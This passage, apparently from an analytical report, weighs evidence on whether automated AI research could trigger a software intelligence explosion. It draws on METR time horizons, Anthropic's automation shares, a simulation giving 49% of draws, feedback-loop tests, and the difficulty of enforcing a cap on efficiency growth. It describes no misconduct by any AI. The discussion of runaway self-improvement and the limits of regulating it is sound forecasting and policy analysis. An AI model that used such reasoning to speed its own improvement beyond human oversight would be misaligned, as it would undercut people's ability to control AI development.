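| Data | Fit starts at | Tasks above that length | k | r_C with other inputs at baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's timed tasks | 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 1.4 |
| METR's timed tasks | 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 1.9 |
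| METR's timed tasks | 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 3.45 |
| Open-source developers' issues | 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 4.9 |
| GDPval, converted to hours of work | 8 hours | 330 | 0.34 | 0.9 |

The fourth row uses a METR study of 16 experienced programmers working on 246 real issues from their own projects. But METR asked them to choose issues that would take at most two hours or to split up longer ones, and the longest took ten hours. The index of 1.87 therefore has the same upward bias.

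GDPval is a set of 1,320 professional tasks from 44 occupations, and its longest task takes 605 hours. Tadepalli reports an index of 1.34 for GDPval but cautions that this figure, which appears to support the baseline, counts tasks and not hours. If the number of tasks longer than T falls as T^(−1.34), the hours in those tasks fall only as T^(−0.34), because each longer task contains more work. That puts k at 0.34, below the bottom of Tadepalli's range. With the other inputs at baseline, the capability condition fails whenever k is below 0.38.

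GDPval is weak evidence about AI research because it covers occupations across the economy, professionals reported the times themselves, and the index depends on just two numbers, the 75th percentile and the longest task. But it is the only one of the three data sets that has tasks in the range that matters, and it suggests that the capability condition is much closer to failing than a baseline of 3.45 implies.

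The tail of long tasks may also be thinner than raw project lengths suggest, because a team can split a three-month project into pieces that each take a day, as the programmers split their issues. AI then needs only a one-day horizon for each piece. How much splitting helps depends on whether AI can plan the split and combine the results, or whether people have to.

### How fast horizons are growing

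The growth of the horizon is better supported than the tail index. METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023 with its earlier task suite and 131 days after it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Since 2024, the doubling time has been 89 days, which would raise r_C to 5.1. *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports a similar trend on a separate machine-learning benchmark, with a doubling time of 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, which would make r_C 3.1.

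*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, recalculated the trend to allow for errors in the human times, including failed attempts and guessed lengths. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

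The task suite is almost too easy to measure current models. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that very long tasks are scarce and their completion times are often guesses. According to Anthropic, METR said only that the later Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least" 16 hours. Small analytical choices also matter more now. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but affected older models' horizons less. An error that grows with the horizon also changes the estimated growth rate.

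*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to its full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

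### Whether length is what makes a task hard

If poor judgement is what keeps AI from taking over research tasks, being able to complete longer tasks may not be enough. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America attributes the gap to the difficulty of using reinforcement learning to train models to make decisions such as choosing a new research direction. A researcher might make that decision in an afternoon, so AI would already be able to make it if task length were the only limit.

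Most of METR's older tasks avoid such difficulties. Tadepalli reports that METR rates its tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", and that the average task has 3.2 and none has more than eight. METR acknowledges that its tasks differ systematically from real work because they have automatic scoring, a clear scope and little outside context. Debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research are less tidy, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

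Even on METR's own tasks, difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

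Models have crossed the easy stretch since 2023, so the trend over that period could overstate progress, but later growth suggests otherwise. Between February and November 2025, the longest horizon in METR's data rose from 60 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 320 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling about every 113 days. All of that growth was above the easy stretch, though the estimated doubling time rests on only two models.

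Research work that AI can't do, however long the tasks it can handle, is a bigger problem for the formula. Suppose that 5% of research hours go to judgements of this kind. The human-only share would then fall towards 5% but no further, and capability returns would eventually drop to zero, whatever the values of k and g_h. At σ = 0.61, research capacity could still rise to about 2,200 times what people produce alone, so the limit might not matter for a long time. At σ = 0, the limit would be 20 times.

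AI judgement may improve too. The capability condition requires only that people's share of the work keeps shrinking quickly, whether or not better judgement comes from longer time horizons. But METR's time horizons can't show whether that share keeps shrinking quickly in work that depends on judgement.

### How much of the growth comes from software

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that horizons grow in proportion to effective training compute. They put algorithmic progress at 1.27 log points a year, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 3.61. Training compute at the frontier grew 4.5-fold a year, or 1.50 log points, so

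s = 1.27 / (1.27 + 1.50) = 0.46

and the interval for algorithmic progress gives a range from 0.31 to 0.71. Tadepalli checks this against two other estimates. The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* attributes 52% of progress to software, and the older finding that pretraining efficiency nearly triples each year implies 40%.

A recent statement by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests that software's share is higher. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. If outsiders have overestimated compute,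 they have probably credited it with gains that came from software.

"Dominated" implies a share above one half, but doesn't give an exact figure. At s = 0.5, r_C would be 3.8, and at 0.71 it would be 5.4. As an invented example, if Anthropic's effective training compute grew at the 2.77 log points a year in the calculation above while its training compute doubled each year, software would account for 75% of that growth.

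METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides evidence about the share, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. If compute supplied 54% of the earlier growth and still contributes at the same rate, it supplies 27% of the doubled growth, so s is 0.73.

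That higher share shouldn't be combined in the formula with the old growth in research input, because AI now does much of the research. Cotra (2026) roughly estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the speed-up requires AI to multiply researchers' labour about tenfold. If AI provided that entire increase within a year and horizon growth also doubled, r_C would be about 3.0, slightly below the baseline.

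A large software share in the past also doesn't guarantee progress on fixed compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If algorithmic progress were half as fast with constant training compute, as Forethought thinks possible, r_C would fall from 3.45 to 1.7. If it were limited to 0.42 log points a year, Gundlach and colleagues' upper limit for gains at small scale, r_C would be 1.1. Kaplan's evidence therefore makes the capability condition more likely to hold mainly if software progress doesn't depend on growing compute.

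### Counting tasks inside a laboratory

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, uses a more direct method. Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 categories of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. This is close to what Tadepalli's model requires, but Anthropic published only overall shares, not the categories or their ratings.

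Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If everything else counts as human work, the human share fell from 99% to 74% in five months, or 0.70 log points a year. The capability condition requires a rate of 0.34 at σ = 0.61. r_C is therefore 2.1 if all of the fall is attributed to software, and 0.95 if 46% is.

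These figures are much less favourable than METR's horizons imply. With a 16-hour horizon, the length-based formula leaves 12% of the work to people, not 74%. Before the adjustment for software, it also predicts that the human-only share shrinks at 2.5 log points a year, more than three times as fast as Anthropic's figures show.

Part of the gap arises because the two methods count different things. AI may be able to do tasks that staff haven't yet handed over, and a 50% chance of success isn't enough for most people to stop checking its work, so Anthropic's count may understate what AI can do. But it could overstate how fast AI is improving, because some of the rise since March may come from staff learning to delegate work that AI could already do.

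Two observations are also too few to show which path the trend will follow. If the human share keeps falling by a quarter every five months, AI will complete about 45% of the work by January 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first and then quickly. If the odds that AI completes a given piece of work keep multiplying at the same rate as they did between March and August, AI's share will be about 92% by January. The capability condition would be close to its threshold on the first path and easily met on the second, for as long as the second path lasted.

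The kind of work left to automate matters more than the next few months of growth. According to Globaia's summary of METR's assessment, AI speeds up research at Anthropic mainly by helping people and can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers there see "signs of life". Chan and colleagues add that no data exist on which research tasks will stay hard to automate. Repeating Anthropic's ratings of its 378 categories over time could show whether AI is making progress on the hard tasks or only finishing the easier ones.

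## What the estimates say when put together

The central estimates of efficiency returns (1.07) and capability returns (3.45) are both above one, but the data allow values below one for each. Tadepalli therefore ran a simulation, drawing random values for all six inputs 200,000 times and counting how often both returns exceeded one. The inputs are the growth rates of efficiency, research input and the time horizon, software's share of horizon growth, the tail index of task lengths, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ).

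| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold (an explosion) | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

The efficiency condition holds in 56% of the draws and the capability condition in 85%. If the two were independent, both would hold in about 48% of draws. The actual share is slightly higher because both returns are divided by the growth of research input, so low input growth raises both. The smaller of the two returns in each draw has a median of 0.99, although each return's own median is above one.

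Apart from that shared denominator, Tadepalli treats the two returns as unrelated. This is questionable, since faster algorithmic progress would probably raise both efficiency growth and software's share of horizon growth. But dropping this assumption can't change the result much, because with single shares of 56% and 85%, the joint share must lie between 41% and 56%.

### Why 49% is not the probability of an explosion

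Tadepalli says that the 49% is not a probability, and chose the ranges to span the published evidence rather than to express how likely each value is. For example, the simulation treats every value of σ from 0 to 0.83 as equally likely because nobody has measured σ for AI research. The data come from past AI development, and every draw assumes that the model is right.

The joint share is particularly sensitive to the central value chosen for efficiency growth. The table shows roughly what the share would be if other published values were used instead and everything else, including the width of the range, stayed the same.

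| Central growth of efficiency (log points a year) | Basis | Share of draws with an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | Gundlach and colleagues' upper limit for gains at small scale | about 5% |
| 0.57 | Measured energy efficiency on the same hardware | about 15% |
| 0.92 | Tadepalli's weighted average | 49% |
| 1.17 | Inference prices alone | about 65% |
| 2.30 | Ho's best guess for training efficiency | about 85% |

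The near-even result therefore comes from averaging sources that give very different answers. Widening the pooled range to reflect this disagreement would still give about 50%.

The model's omissions matter more. If research needs experiments that AI labour can't replace, an explosion has to meet a third condition, which can only lower the share. If progress on fixed training compute is half as fast as the historical data suggest, both returns halve and the share drops to about 5%. Full automation of research would raise the share to 56%, because only the efficiency condition would remain. Superhuman research judgement could raise it further. Nobody knows how these effects combine, so the simulation supports the claim that an explosion is plausible, but it doesn't support a forecast near 50%.

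### Which measurement would help most

Tadepalli also calculated how much of the uncertainty about the outcome would disappear, on average, after learning one input exactly. He measured uncertainty as the variance, p(1 − p), where p is the share of draws with an explosion. The variance is close to its maximum when p is 49% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

Learning the growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty. Learning the growth rate of research input would remove 11%, and learning any one of the other four inputs would remove 2% or less. Learning all five inputs other than efficiency would remove only 24%. The remaining 31% depends on how efficiency combines with the other inputs. For example, if efficiency grows at 0.9 a year, the result still depends on whether research input grows at 0.7 or 1.1.

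No draw in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produces an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. In the slowest fifth, efficiency grows at less than about 0.66 a year, and research input never grows at less than 0.64, so the efficiency condition almost always fails. In the fastest fifth, efficiency grows at more than about 1.29, above the highest rate for research input, so the efficiency condition always holds and the outcome depends only on the capability condition. The 0% is less conclusive than it looks, because many draws in the slowest fifth would pass if research input grew at 0.21, the rate for research and engineering staff across the whole sector.

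The result has almost no sensitivity to growth in the time horizon, partly because the range for that growth is narrow and partly because the capability condition usually holds anyway. Research on capability could still be valuable, because the simulation assumes that task length determines what AI can do and that the amount of work falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Evidence against either assumption could change the result, but no input in the simulation represents such evidence.

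Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of the draws, which Tadepalli considers a more robust result than the 49%. One reason to agree is that the growth of research input cancels out when comparing the two returns, so doubts about staff numbers don't affect which is lower. But the result depends on the efficiency estimate. If that estimate were centred on Ho's 2.30, capability would have the lower return in roughly 60% of draws.

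### A test of today's feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues use a different test that doesn't require knowing which tasks AI can do. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

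They set the first term at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. The last term is about 6.5, based on the relationship between training compute and ECI scores, so the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

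To estimate the actual gain, they start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that a model from the same period, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, that is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. The table shows how the result changes with the uplift, using continuous rates.

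| Uplift over 16 points | Gain per point (log points) | Strength of the loop (1 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.021 | 0.14 |
| 2-fold | 0.043 | 0.28 |
| 4-fold | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| 11.7-fold | 0.154 | 1.00 |

The first two rows correspond to a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), whose median respondents said AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew that people tend to overestimate these gains. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone produced more than a twofold uplift at Anthropic, because its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

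An uplift in people's work also raises research effort by less than the uplift itself, since research uses chips as well as labour. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 1.6-fold, and the strength of the loop drops from 0.56 to 0.19.

The first term is just as uncertain, and it could reverse the conclusion. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho believes, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% estimate would exceed it. Like Tadepalli's simulation, this test depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving.

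### How the two results fit together

A loop that is too weak today can still become strong enough later. Suppose AI can do every research task and efficiency returns are 1.2, but AI so far supplies only a tenth of research effort. A 1% increase in AI labour then raises research effort by 0.1%, and the loop has a strength of 0.12. Once AI supplies nine tenths of the effort, the strength is 1.08 with the same returns. Cunningham and colleagues' 9% is an average over a period that began with AI contributing very little, while Tadepalli's returns describe where growth ends up once AI does nearly everything.

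Tadepalli's formula for the human-only share also does not cover part of that period, because it applies only to time horizons above four hours and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of one hour. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 probably understates the current value.

The two tests can also disagree the other way. During a temporary acceleration, a laboratory would pass a test of the current loop but would never meet Tadepalli's definition of an explosion.

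### Whether research is already speeding up

The best evidence on current acceleration is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has probably doubled in pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, staff and AI use. They estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

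Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check how well it supports the central figure.

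Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with no lasting change in pace, could explain the public models alone, but argues that this explanation no longer works once unreleased internal models are included.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI is therefore speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. If they are right, whether a software intelligence explosion happens may soon depend only on the efficiency condition.

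A doubled pace doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because Anthropic's progress also benefited from growth in chips and staff. As a simplified example, suppose that the technology level, A, and the research input from staff and chips had both been tripling every year. The next year, the input from staff and chips triples again, but A rises ninefold and its growth rate ends up twice as high as before. If the duplication parameter (λ) and idea difficulty (β) are both one, research output must have risen 18-fold, ninefold to offset harder ideas and twofold to double the pace. Staff and chips account for a factor of three, so AI accounts for the other factor of six. That is less than the ninefold rise in A, so progress would have slowed if staff and chips had stayed fixed.

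If λ and β are both 0.5 instead, research output must have risen 36-fold and AI's contribution 12-fold. AI's contribution would then have grown faster than A, so progress would have accelerated. The same observed doubling therefore fits either outcome. In both cases, some of AI's contribution may have come from running it on more chips, which would make the loop weaker than calculated here.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is useful evidence about the near future, but a year of growing chip supply wouldn't reveal a bottleneck that appears only when that growth stops.

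Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Cotra summarises it as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause, and reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic had said in August that the speed-up was not yet a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. Neither figure is precise enough to show whether the speed-up had reached a factor of two.

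OpenAI's account of its research acceleration in September 2026 mostly describes how much work AI does, not how much faster its models improve. The rise in agents' running time over the summer probably came more from wider adoption and the shift of research compute into AI coding than from high returns.

### The case that the loop is far too weak

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reads OpenAI's data as evidence that the self-improvement loop is weak, and estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam compares measured progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads to an explosion, and argues that real research is harder than benchmarks. Naam also argues that even impressive levels of AI use bring sharply diminishing returns, and that merely keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Naam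 still expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of other technologies.

In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, an uplift of only 1.3- to 1.6-fold over the 16 points means that the loop needs to be 5 to 10 times stronger. That uplift is near the bottom of what people report, but it is plausible given how much they may overestimate. A fourfold uplift in labour gives a similar figure if labour counts for one third of research effort. The size of the gap therefore depends on unsettled assumptions about uplift and compute, as well as on the returns to research.

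Naam's claim that there are no signs of runaway acceleration has held up less well. The essay appeared in September 2026, about six weeks before METR published its assessment, and Mowshowitz's point about unreleased models explains how public data could have missed a change. METR's finding doesn't refute the argument about the strength of the loop, though, because the faster pace may still require growth in chips and staff. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog Noahpinion, calls it cogent but dependent on many assumptions. He doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because AI may soon surpass people at most things even without an explosion.

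Forecasters have been surprised in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a pilot study from August 2025 in which experts gave a median 20% chance, and superforecasters 8%, that growth in effective training compute would triple by 2029. Little more than a year later, METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's rate of improvement had already nearly tripled. The two measures differ, so this doesn't show that the forecast event has happened, but it is a reason to doubt confident claims that strong acceleration is far away.

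### Limiting efficiency growth

Tadepalli infers that a government trying to prevent an explosion should focus on efficiency. In the model, if a cap kept efficiency returns at or below one, no rate of capability progress could produce an explosion. Efficiency also has the lower return more often than capability does, so slowing it would usually reduce the long-run acceleration directly.

At the central estimate, the cap would have to reduce efficiency returns by only about 6% to prevent an explosion. With research input growing at 0.86 a year, efficiency growth would fall from 0.92 to 0.86, or from about 2.5-fold a year to 2.4-fold. The cut is small because the estimated return is close to one, which doesn't mean an explosion would be easy to prevent. If the true return were 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's 95% range, the cut would have to be 60%. If it were below one, no cut would be needed.

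A regulator couldn't tell these cases apart with present data, because published estimates of efficiency growth range from 0.09 to 2.30 a year and the proposed cut is only 0.06. The cap would also limit the ratio of efficiency gains to research input, so the regulator would have to measure research input inside the laboratories, including the growing amount of work done by AI. A company that reported more research effort could justify faster efficiency gains under the same limit.

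Enforcement would be even harder. Efficiency improves through many small changes, such as better code for running models, smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, and shorter reasoning. Many of these need no large training run that an inspector could notice. These changes also make AI cheaper for customers and reduce its electricity use, so a broad limit would sacrifice some of those benefits.

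Tadepalli counts better work as efficiency, along with lower running costs, so a limit on running costs alone would not cover improvements in research judgement. A limit that did cover them would no longer be a narrow restriction on cheaper AI, because it would also restrict much of what most people call capability.

Even a perfectly enforced cap would allow a large acceleration. The laboratory in the earlier example has 1,000 units of AI labour per unit of human labour and capability returns of 2. If its efficiency returns were held at one instead of 0.8, the model predicts that progress would reach more than nine times its original pace after six doublings of A and eventually settle at about eleven times that pace. Holding efficiency returns to 0.5 would still allow a temporary speed-up of about 2.7-fold. Preventing an explosion in Tadepalli's sense is therefore not enough to give institutions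 time to adapt. The case for a cap also assumes a fixed stock of chips, and growth in chips could supply the AI labour that slower efficiency gains didn't.

Better measurement is a more practical first step. Tadepalli calls for it, as do Cunningham and colleagues, who want companies to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided among people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would help show whether a much larger AI workforce could speed up research without more chips for experiments.
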